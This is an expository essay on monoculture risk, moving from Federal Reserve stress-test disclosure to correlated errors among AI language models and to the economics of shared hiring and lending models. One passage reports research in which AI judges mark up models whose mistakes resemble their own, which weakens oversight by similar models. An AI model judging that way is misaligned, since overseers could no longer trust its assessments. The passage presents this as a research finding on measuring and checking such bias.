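Supervisors also use risk models. Each year the Federal Reserve tests large US banks against the same hypothetical severe recession, using its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose. These stress tests began in 2009, during the financial crisis, and now help set the stress capital buffer, which large banks must hold on top of their minimum capital requirement. Banks therefore have good reason to want to know how the models work.

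The Fed long refused to give banks the full details of its stress-test models. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, defended that policy in a 2013 speech, *Stress Testing Banks* (Bernanke, 2013). The Fed was using more than 40 models to project losses and revenues at 18 banks, and bankers complained that the process was a "black box". Bernanke agreed that they should understand the models in general terms, but worried that if the Fed published the full details, banks would lose interest in their own models and adopt the Fed's, which would make the test easier to pass. The result would be a "model monoculture", vulnerable to a single common failure. Differences between the Fed's results and the banks' own were also useful information that Bernanke wanted to preserve.

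Disclosure could also do harm even if no bank copied the Fed's model. Suppose the model predicts a 4% loss on some type of loan in a severe recession, when the real loss would be 8%. A bank with capital of 80 holds 100 of these loans, so the model underestimates the bank's loss by 4. If the bank can study the model, it may notice that these loans require too little capital and buy 200 more. The model would then underestimate its loss by 12, or 15% of its capital. Other banks can read the same document and could do the same. The model would be no less accurate on each loan, but banks would hold more of the loans whose losses it underestimates.

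The Fed took a partial step towards disclosure in 2019 with its notice *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used in the Federal Reserve's Supervisory Stress Test*. In December 2024 it announced that it would revise its stress tests, and banking groups sued it the same month for more transparency and a say in how it makes the rules. In an October 2025 memo, Federal Reserve staff asked the Board to publish the models for public comment and to adopt a standing process for comment on important changes to them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) notes that a second proposal covered the scenarios for the 2026 test and the models that generate them.

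The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by 6 votes to 1, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. A report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, sets out the main changes:

- Every year the Fed will ask for public comment on its scenarios and on important changes to its models.
- Banks with large trading operations will face two imagined market shocks instead of one, and the shock that causes the larger loss will count.
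- From 2028, the capital buffer will depend on the average of a bank's last two test results. The delay means that only models that have been open to public comment will enter the average.

The Fed expects these changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, argued that a transparent, detailed and risk-sensitive test would give the public more assurance that capital requirements reflect the risks banks take. Two banking associations said that public participation would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital.

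Michael Barr, who cast the vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, said the Fed should stop using such a hollow exercise to set capital requirements. He wants supervisors to use stress tests flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would have much less reason to study how the Fed tests them if the results did not set their capital requirements.

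Neither Bowman nor the banking associations address Bernanke's worry about monoculture in the arguments 鲍 reports, and none of the changes listed above requires banks to keep models that differ from the Fed's. The changes might still help indirectly, because outsiders who can read a model may find a blind spot that the Fed's reviewers missed, and fixing it would make everyone who depends on the model safer. But banks will probably write many of the comments, and they have more reason to report an overestimated loss than an underestimated one. The second market shock makes it harder to prepare for one particular crisis, but it does less to address a weakness in the model itself, which could persist whatever scenario the Fed uses.

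### Do banks imitate the Fed?

Good evidence on imitation is scarce. The Risk.net article *DFAST monoculture is its own test* (DFAST is the test's abbreviation) cites a 2017 working paper from the Office of Financial Research, a US government body. The paper compared banks' loan losses under the Fed's two scenarios at the time, "adverse" and "severely adverse", and found a nearly perfect straight-line relationship. If one loan portfolio lost 2% in the milder scenario and 4% in the harsher one, a portfolio that lost 3% in the first would lose about 6% in the second. The researchers worried that this predictability would encourage banks to prepare for the test and neglect less obvious risks.

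This is evidence about the Fed's model more than about the banks. It shows that the second scenario added very little information to the first, not that banks could predict their results before either scenario was run, let alone that they had copied the model. The Fed had not yet published its models in full, so the finding also suggests that secrecy was not enough to make the test unpredictable.

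Nobody can repeat the study with recent results, because the Fed has used only the severely adverse scenario since 2020. Most banks now take part only every other year, which leaves gaps in the data.

Banks' own stress tests have become rarer too. Originally, every bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run one with its own models. Since reforms in 2019, only the eight US banks that regulators class as globally systemically important must do so every year. The next group does so every two years, and most banks with less than $250 billion are exempt. Bill Dudley, then head of the New York Fed, explained in 2011 why such tests mattered: a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem never finds out whether the child can do it alone. The Fed used to protect the diversity of banks' models by keeping its own models partly secret and by requiring many banks to run theirs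 in parallel. It has now largely given up the secrecy, after already cutting back the parallel tests.

The Fed can still look for imitation at the eight banks that run their own stress test every year, because it sees their loss estimates as well as its own. If the banks' estimates move closer to the Fed's over the next few years, banks may be copying the Fed, or both sides may be getting better at predicting losses. Comparing the estimates with banks' actual losses would help distinguish these explanations, though the strongest evidence would come from a severe recession.

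## How alike are the AI models now in use?

Language models make the same mistakes more often than their accuracy alone would predict, and the better ones seem to be more alike than the weaker ones. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from shared origins and how much from hard questions. Their data come mostly from exam-style tests of models that are about two years old. Regulators know something about who supplies financial firms' models, but very little about whether those models make mistakes on the same cases.

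### Who supplies the models

A 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that a third of the firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years earlier. When firms named their suppliers, the top three model suppliers received 44% of the mentions of model suppliers, and the top three cloud companies received 73% of the mentions of cloud suppliers. These shares don't show how many decisions depend on each supplier.

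Few financial firms could build a leading model themselves. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, notes in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that the cost and the shortage of talent often leave a firm to choose between a leading model built by another company and no generative AI at all. Some technology companies supply both the models and the computing infrastructure, so a firm that switches models may still depend on the same company.

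ECB president Christine Lagarde said in a speech on 30 September 2026 that nearly nine in ten of the euro-area banks the ECB supervises directly already use generative AI (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). Most current uses give the AI little autonomy. In a survey this year, 5% of asset managers said they had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

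On 18 November, the ECB published a longer study of the subject, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that AI could expose banks and asset managers to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks. It also warned about their reliance on a concentrated group of model and cloud providers.

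European firms had already experienced one such shared risk in June, when a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led the models' provider to suspend access to both. Access to one returned within weeks, but the other remained limited to organizations vetted by the US administration. Firms that relied on these models lost them at the same time, regardless of how they used them.

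Smaller interruptions may matter too. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. Both cases show that many firms or traders can lose the same tool at the same time, but not that the tool leads them to the same decisions while it is working.

Regulators have hardly any data on how alike the AI models now in use are. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Only a few collected any data on whether AI makes firms' market behaviour more alike. The FSB found no direct indicator of this, such as a measure of how AI models interact, and suggested instead counting how many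 institutions use each popular model.

Even that count would be hard to get right. If two lenders each modify the same supplier's model, one may report it as a third-party model and the other as its own. Weistroffer faced a similar difficulty because the available surveys of AI use differ in their definitions, questions and the firms they cover.

### Two models that are each 90% accurate

A regulator with access to the models could test them on the same cases. The simplest measure of similarity is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong. Suppose two lending models are each right on 900 of the same 1,000 past applications. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 810 applications and both wrong on about 10, so their raw agreement will be about 82%. Two independent models that were right only half the time would agree on about 50%.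 Raw agreement is therefore high for accurate models even if their errors are unrelated.

Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what independent models with the same accuracies would produce, here 82%.

| How the models' errors relate | Both wrong | Both right | Raw agreement | Error consistency |
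|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 810 | 82% | 0 |
| Partly shared | 40 | 840 | 88% | 0.33 |
| Identical | 100 | 900 | 100% | 1 |

The second row has four times as many applicants whom both models get wrong as the first row, but raw agreement is only six percentage points higher.

Two models can both be wrong and still disagree on a question with four possible answers, which is impossible on a yes-or-no question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If each model picked at random from the three wrong answers, they would match a third of the time.

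This measure doesn't show how often two models fail together, and for yes-or-no decisions it is always 100%. A regulator who wants to know how many applicants two lenders would both misjudge needs the "both wrong" column of the table.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity with CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA has the same form as error consistency, but it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of confidence. If one model gives "approve" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, their top answers differ even though their probabilities are nearly identical.

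Suppose the 1,000 cases were four-option questions, the models were fully confident in every answer, and they gave the same wrong answer on 24 of the 40 questions they both missed. They would agree on 864 questions, or 86.4%. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or 81.3%, so CAPA would be about 0.27. Error consistency would still be 0.33, because it also counts as agreement the 16 questions on which the models gave different wrong answers.

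### Mistakes in common

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers on two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a common set of questions. They compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% at random.

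Models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm. The estimates imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match about 74% of the time.

A regulator who judged the diversity of AI models by counting suppliers could overestimate it. Google's model text-unicorn gave the same wrong answer as palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

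The third dataset was closer to a real decision. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions across 1,800 pairings, and the researchers rated 450 of them by hand. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65, even between models from different companies. This figure probably overstates how much the models shared errors, because if the researchers rated a pairing too low, every model that rated it correctly would seem to have made the same mistake.

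Goel and colleagues examined whether better models are more alike. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, because one might be a later version of the other. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Changing the underlying architecture didn't seem enough to avoid it.

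If the trend continues, the market could lose diversity as models improve, even if the number of suppliers stays the same. But neither study covers the latest models. The newest models in the résumé test included GPT-4o mini and an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet. Multiple-choice questions also differ from decisions about loans or trades, which may have no answer key and whose outcomes may take years to appear.

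Some of the apparent similarity may come from the tests. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models may prefer them. Good models will also tend to agree on a right answer that a faulty answer key marks as an error.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Two unrelated models can look alike just because some cases are harder than others. In the example above, suppose that both models get 750 easy applications right, and that each independently gets 40% of the other 250 wrong. Each model is still 90% accurate overall, but both are wrong on 40 (16%) of the hard applications. This gives the second row of the table, with an error consistency of 0.33.

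*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which shares an author with Kim and colleagues' study, applied this idea to data from the same two leaderboards. The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(right answer) = N(a × θ + d)

N is the standard normal distribution, as in the Basel formula. θ is the model's ability, d reflects how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Once the researchers let questions differ in difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared. For some pairs of models, the excess went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

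That doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method has to infer difficulty from the models' own failures. If every model fails on a case because they all learned from the same flawed data, the method will classify it as a hard case. It would do the same with the applicants described in the first section, a rare group who were qualified but missing from the training data.

When the researchers fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training data. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. Much the same happened with 40 models of one type, called random forests, that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. With no other kind of model for comparison, the method counted their shared mistakes as hard cases, so monoculture may be hardest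 to detect when the models in use are most alike.

A sufficiently flexible baseline can provably explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which causes of agreement they will treat as normal, and defend that choice. They should also check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable baselines and with other sets of models and questions.

The researchers concluded that some monoculture exists among the Hugging Face models. These models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them and how, rather than which subjects they were good at. For Helm, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to detect the similarity.

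Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a major reason for the trend they saw. The two findings are compatible because difficulty could explain much of the agreement between models at any one time without explaining why better models agree more.

When two models misjudge the same applicant, the remedy depends on the cause. If the error comes from shared training data, a lender with a differently trained model might judge the applicant correctly, but switching models won't help much if the application doesn't contain enough information.

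### When firms adapt the same model

Firms often adapt a foundation model to their own use, and some adaptations leave its errors almost unchanged. On Helm, a version of Meta's Llama model that can also process images gave the same wrong answer as a related text-only version on 97% of the questions that both missed. General training to follow instructions may even make models more alike, since Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger among models with such training.

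Fine-tuning on a firm's own data is a more promising way to make models differ, since Bommasani and colleagues found that it produced less uniform outcomes than linear probing. But if two lenders fine-tune the same model on similar loans, or on data from the same credit bureau, fine-tuning may create much less difference between them.

Giving models different instructions also makes their decisions somewhat more diverse. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models with between 1 billion and 141 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, to compare two common worries about automated decisions. One is that all models will treat a person identically, leaving no second chance. The other is that equally accurate models will treat the same person so differently that the outcome is arbitrary. The results fell somewhere in between.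 The models were clearly similar, but varying the prompts produced some diversity.

Diversity that comes only from how instructions are worded may not be worth much. If a lender approves an applicant only because its instructions to the model used a different phrase, the applicant gets a second chance, but the lender hasn't learned anything new about the borrower. An instruction to treat seasonal income as stable is more useful, because it changes how the model interprets the evidence.

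Making a model's output more random isn't a reliable substitute for using different models. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models produced less varied text and code than the material they had learned from. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of that work, changing the prompts or randomness settings didn't solve the problem, which was worse in models trained on human feedback.

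Agents are harder to compare because they make many choices in a row. Suppose two agents handle a loan application in 20 steps and have a 95% chance of making the same choice at each step. If those chances are independent, the agents will take the same path only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Yet both might refuse the applicant, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty credit score. A regulator who compared only their logs would think they were more different than they are, but could miss real differences in how they reached their decisions by comparing only the decisions.

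Few measurements exist of how alike agents are in real use. Gradient Institute (2026) says that empirical evidence has started to confirm its earlier warning that agents with shared weaknesses can fail together. It points out that when several agents all approve a piece of work, a human overseer will usually take this as a sign of reliability, although agents with the same weakness would also agree. Researchers have mostly used theory and experiments to study the separate question of how agents that are alike behave towards one another.

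### Supervisors with the same blind spots

The economist Jon Danielsson pointed out in 2026 that supervisors may rent the same models as the firms they watch, and so share their blind spots. This is plausible because the Financial Stability Board encourages authorities to explore AI tools for monitoring, and those authorities have much the same suppliers to choose from as banks do.

Suppose a lender's model makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. Its supervisor runs the same applications through another model that is also 90% accurate and investigates every case on which the two models disagree. Based on the figures in the earlier table, the supervisor would find 90 of the lender's errors if the models' errors were independent, but only 60 if they were partly shared. If the supervisor and the lender used the same model in the same way, the supervisor would find none, because their results would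 never differ.

Experiments with AI judges suggest this is a practical problem. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One version of Alibaba's Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

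Kim and colleagues found that judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. They recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers. A bank supervisor could do this with loans that borrowers have since repaid or defaulted on. It would be much harder for applicants every lender refused, since nobody finds out whether they would have repaid.

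## Does a shared model shut people out or make decisions worse?

A shared model can shut people out altogether, mainly where decision-makers don't have a fixed number of places to fill. In hiring, where the number of jobs is roughly fixed, a shared model mostly changes who goes without a job. It can also make decisions worse overall, even when it is more accurate than any firm's own model. How much worse depends on the kind of errors the models make and on whether firms can choose an alternative.

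### The same people, rejected everywhere

If one employer rejects an applicant for a bad reason, she can apply to another. But if every employer uses the same model, the next one will probably reject her for the same reason. Hedden and Raghavan call this the most prominent objection to monoculture and credit it to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors.

Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that one employer with a silly rule, such as favoring left-handed applicants, doesn't normally wrong the people he rejects, because he has no duty to choose his staff well. But when thousands of recruiters follow a model with such a rule, it cuts the same people off from a large share of all jobs, a serious harm that nothing about the rule justifies. A model could pass the usual fairness tests for race and sex and still do this to individuals. Hedden and Raghavan mention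 Kyle Behm, who kept failing to get jobs and eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

Bommasani and colleagues use the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. They accept that human recruiters are prejudiced too, but some more than others. They cite a 2021 study by Kline and co-authors, in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Applicants can avoid the most biased firms by applying elsewhere, but this doesn't help if every firm buys the same software. One supplier, HireVue, had 700 corporate customers in 2021, including over 30% of the Fortune 100.

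*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often every available system fails on the same case. It used an audit of commercial AI services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In each of eleven datasets, three services had classified the same images, recordings or texts. The table shows four of the datasets, and its third column gives the product of the three services' error rates.

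| Dataset | Error rate of the best service | All three wrong, if errors were independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (AFNET) | 27.7% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Other reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

In all eleven datasets, all three services failed the same person at least about three times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. This rate was often around half the best service's error rate, so when the best service got a person wrong, there was roughly an even chance that the other two did too.

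Some of these cases were hard. In one set of face images, the services failed together more often on those that human labelers disagreed about. But they also failed together on some images that nearly all the labelers agreed on.

Better models didn't help these people much. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon cut its error rate on the WAIMAI reviews by 2.5 percentage points. It fixed its mistakes on 78 reviews that all three services had got wrong, but made new ones on 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number of shared failures didn't fall. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, an average of only 10% came on cases that both other services got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the possible improvements.

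Human experts can be even more alike than models. Toups and colleagues compared two models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results were more uniform. But the models' shared failures varied with skin color. On the darkest skin, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin color.

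These classification tests date from 2020 to 2022. They show that different companies' systems fail on the same cases, but they don't measure how many people lose a job or a loan as a result.

### With a fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a candidate rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by all, even if the firms share a model. The firm that hires first takes the top candidate, and the next firm takes the runner-up. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whichever models the firms use. Peng and Garg (2023) made the same point in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*.

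Hedden and Raghavan's smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Firm 1 chooses first. Nobody knows anything about the models, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a model, there are six possible rankings, and C goes without a job in the two that put C last, a one-in-three chance.

If each firm has its own model, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. For C to go without a job, firm 1 has to rank A or B first, which happens in four of its six rankings. Firm 2 then has to rank the other one above C, which happens in three of its six. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs, again one in three.

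The reply also shows that an example from Toups and colleagues depends on an assumption about the number of jobs. In the example, three companies are hiring from ten great candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two, those two have no job, whereas if each rejects a different pair, everyone finds a job. But if each company has eight openings and all three reject the same two people, the other eight can't fill 24 jobs, so the companies would have to reconsider the two they rejected or leave jobs empty. If there are only eight jobs in total, two of the ten will be left without one whether the companies reject the same people or different ones.

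A shared model might still be more dangerous for a whole group, such as people of one race, because one model is more likely to be biased against the group than all 90 separate models are. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can miss out without being ranked last by any firm. A candidate whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm ranks a different person first. So whether a group is safer with one model or many depends on how biased the available models are. If every model puts some group at the bottom, a shared model is certain to shut a group out, while separate models might not. If no model is that biased, a shared model can't shut out a whole group, but separate models still could by bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan don't think either assumption is obviously more realistic. A milder bias that most models pick up from common training data seems more likely than either, and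 separate models would give little protection against it.

One model is also easier to audit for bias, because hiring results follow directly from its ranking. With many models, the results also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. Toups and colleagues see the same difficulty, noting that often no company can observe the others' decisions, so none may know whom they have all failed, and none is responsible for that shared failure. A single model has this advantage only if someone with access audits it, since a bias that nobody finds will affect every applicant.

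### Every year, or every résumé

A shared model might leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, because a decent model will respond to new qualifications and recent work. If a shared ranking puts someone new at the bottom, someone new goes without a job, but separate rankings can change and still leave out the same person. Suppose firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top candidate, which leaves B without a job. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire A and C again, and B is still out of work. This shows that separate models can leave out the same person repeatedly, but not that they do so as often as a shared model would, and no employment data settle that question.

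In later work, Creel puts more weight on whether a human ever reads a person's application. If all firms use the same screening tool, no recruiter at any firm sees the résumés it rejects. Hedden and Raghavan think being seen matters little to someone who wouldn't get the job anyway, though they grant that an interview can give a rejected candidate practice and confidence.

Some philosophers think fairness requires giving everyone a chance in proportion to their merit. A fixed shared model seems to fall short of that standard because it gives each candidate a chance of either 0% or 100%, but randomizing can fall further short. If two people want one job and their merits would justify chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger candidate comes closer to those chances than a coin toss does, even though the coin toss gives both of them some chance.

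### Loans don't run out like jobs

The argument from a fixed number of places is weaker for credit, because a lender that approves everyone below a certain probability of default has no set number of loans to hand out. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm keeps a fixed score threshold, people are more likely to be accepted by at least one firm when the models differ. They still think lending resembles hiring, because creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend and a borrower can take on only so much debt.

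That fairly describes a bank that has used up its capital. But a bank with capital to spare can make another loan if it finds another borrower it trusts, so wrongly refusing one applicant doesn't necessarily free up a loan for someone else.

Suppose 1,000 people who would repay and 1,000 who would default each apply to all ten lenders in the first section. Each lender refuses 10% of those who would repay and approves 10% of those who would default.

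| | Good applicants refused by all ten | Bad applicants approved by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 100 | 100 |
| Ten independent models | almost none | 651 |

With separate models, nearly all the good applicants get a loan, but so do most of the bad ones, because at least one lender misjudges them. The lenders would lose money and tighten their standards, which would bring total lending down again, much as Hedden and Raghavan expect. But tighter standards wouldn't necessarily shut out the good applicants. If each lender wrongly approved only 1% of bad applicants, about 96 of them would get a loan, close to the figure for the shared model. Even if each lender then had to refuse 40% of good applicants, the chance that all ten would refuse the same one is about 1 in 10,000.

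This result depends on the lenders' models making independent errors. If the models were as similar as the commercial services in the audit, many good applicants would still be rejected by every lender.

The exclusion argument is strongest where one person's success takes nothing from anyone else. A bank that identifies callers by voice can recognize all of them, and a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another. If every available system fails on someone's voice or skin, no one else gets the service in their place. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

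### Second chances cost money

People also differ in how many applications they can afford. In Peng and Garg's model, applying to more places improves a person's prospects only if the places use separate evaluations. US college applications cost up to $100 each in 2022–2023. In 2021–2022, students who sent 15 or more through the Common Application, a shared admissions form, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Because separate evaluations favor people who apply to more places, colleges that use them may admit richer applicants instead of better ones.

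The effect on gaming is less clear. A trick that raises an applicant's score on a shared model works at every firm that uses it. But even if each firm has its own model, an applicant might do better to study one of them closely than to become a better candidate. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging the models' scores, since a trick that works on only one of ten models raises the average by a tenth of what it adds to that model's score, while real improvement raises all ten scores.

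### A better model, worse hires

If the same number of people miss out whether or not employers share a model, it matters more whether the right people get the jobs. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a more accurate shared model can lead to worse hires overall, even without any unusual shock or breakdown.

In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate one that both firms can get from the same supplier.

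Suppose candidates A, B and C are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm, but the firms don't know which is which. Their rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. It starts from the correct order and divides a ranking's probability by an accuracy number for every pair of candidates in the wrong order. With an accuracy of 2, the six rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
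|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8 in 21 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4 in 21 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 in 21 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2 in 21 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2 in 21 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1 in 21 |

Each firm's own ranking has an accuracy of 2, and the shared ranking has 2.2. The next table gives the average value of a firm's hire when each firm is equally likely to hire first or second.

| | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the shared ranking |
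|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the shared ranking | 6.41 | 6.19 |

A firm gains by adopting the shared ranking whatever the other firm does. It gets 6.41 instead of 6.21 if the other firm doesn't adopt it, and 6.19 instead of 6.14 if the other firm does. So both firms adopt it and get 6.19 each, less than the 6.21 each would have got if neither had adopted it.

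The better shared ranking raises the average value of the first firm's hire from 7.14 to 7.39. But it lowers the average value of the second firm's hire from 5.27 to 5.00, because the second firm no longer ranks the candidates independently. Suppose the first firm has wrongly hired B. The second firm should now hire A, and its own independent ranking would put A above C 76% of the time. A shared ranking that has already put B first puts A above C only 69% of the time.

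The loss in this example is only about 0.2%, and it depends on the shared ranking being slightly better than the firms' own. If the shared ranking's accuracy were below about 2.14, one firm would do better to keep its own ranking. Above about 2.22, the gain in accuracy would more than make up for the loss of a second ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples also show modest losses. In one, with three candidates, the hires were worth about 4% less when both firms used the shared ranking. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value fell from 0.552 to 0.551. They proved that under the Mallows model such a trap exists for any set of candidates and any accuracy of the firms' own rankings. But that model isn't very realistic, because it makes a firm as likely to confuse two neighboring candidates who differ greatly in value as two who are nearly equal. Under another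 common model of rankings, Plackett-Luce, the firms lose nothing by sharing. With one kind of noise and 15 candidates, a firm did better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

### Many firms, and the highest score

Peng and Garg found a much larger effect with many firms. In their model, each firm scores an applicant at her true value plus a random error, and everyone prefers some job to none. The market settles at a common cut-off score, and applicants take the best offer they get. If v is an applicant's true value, P the cut-off and m the number of firms, she gets a job when:

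Shared model: v + X > P

Separate models: v + the highest of X₁, X₂, …, Xₘ > P

Firms that share a model all make the same error, X, so an applicant's outcome depends on a single score. If the firms use separate models, she needs only one of them to score her above the cut-off, so her outcome depends on her highest score.

An applicant's highest score can be a good guide to their quality. Suppose two applicants have true values of 0.7 and 0.4, and scoring errors range evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. If each gets one score, the weaker applicant beats the stronger one about a quarter of the time. If each gets 25 independent scores, the stronger applicant will almost certainly have at least one near their maximum of 1.2, and the weaker at least one near their maximum of 0.9. The weaker applicant's highest score will then beat the stronger applicant's less than once in 10,000 tries.

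As their number grows, firms that evaluate applicants separately come to hire almost exactly the best applicants, even if each evaluation is poor. A shared model makes the same mistakes however many firms use it. It wrongly shuts out strong applicants who had one unlucky score, so the exclusion argument has some merit even when the number of jobs is fixed.

Applicants who do get jobs are better off with the shared model, though. In a simulation with 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 openings, nearly all those hired got their first choice, because a score good enough for one firm was good enough for all. With separate models, hired applicants more often ended up at a firm further down their list. A strong but cautious applicant might prefer separate models, while one more willing to take risks might prefer the shared model.

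The benefit of separate models disappears if evaluations are occasionally very wrong. Peng and Garg (2024) proved in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that when errors have a long tail, meaning that huge overestimates are rare but still common enough to affect who is chosen, selection by separate evaluations becomes random as the number of firms grows.

For example, suppose an evaluation overestimates an applicant by more than 2 points half the time, by more than 10 points a tenth of the time and by more than 100 points a hundredth of the time. With one firm, the middle half of the errors are between 1.3 and 4 points, so an applicant worth 3 points more than another has a real advantage. With 100 firms, the largest of an applicant's 100 errors is between about 73 and 348 points for the middle half of applicants. A true difference of 3 points then hardly matters, because the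 job goes to whoever received the largest overestimate.

Peng and Garg's proofs cover errors with tails lighter or much heavier than those of an exponential distribution. In a simulation with exponential errors, which lie in between, adding firms made little difference. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of error hiring or lending models make. If a well-placed phrase in a résumé can completely fool a model, its errors might well be long-tailed.

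### Why the loss may be smaller in practice

Both models assume that separate evaluations make independent errors. Hedden and Raghavan find this implausible for both people and machines. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and hiring algorithms often learn from overlapping data. As the previous section showed, AI models from different companies also share many errors. Firms lose less by replacing separate models with one the more alike those models already are.

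Peng and Garg also compare a market in which every firm must use the shared model with one in which none does, but real firms can choose. If a shared model overlooks good people, a firm with another source of information can hire them cheaply, and Hedden and Raghavan expect this to limit the damage. They rely on a result in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) (Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper). When firms choose freely among shared and private rankings, and no firm could gain by switching, their hires are worth at least half as much as under the best possible set of choices.

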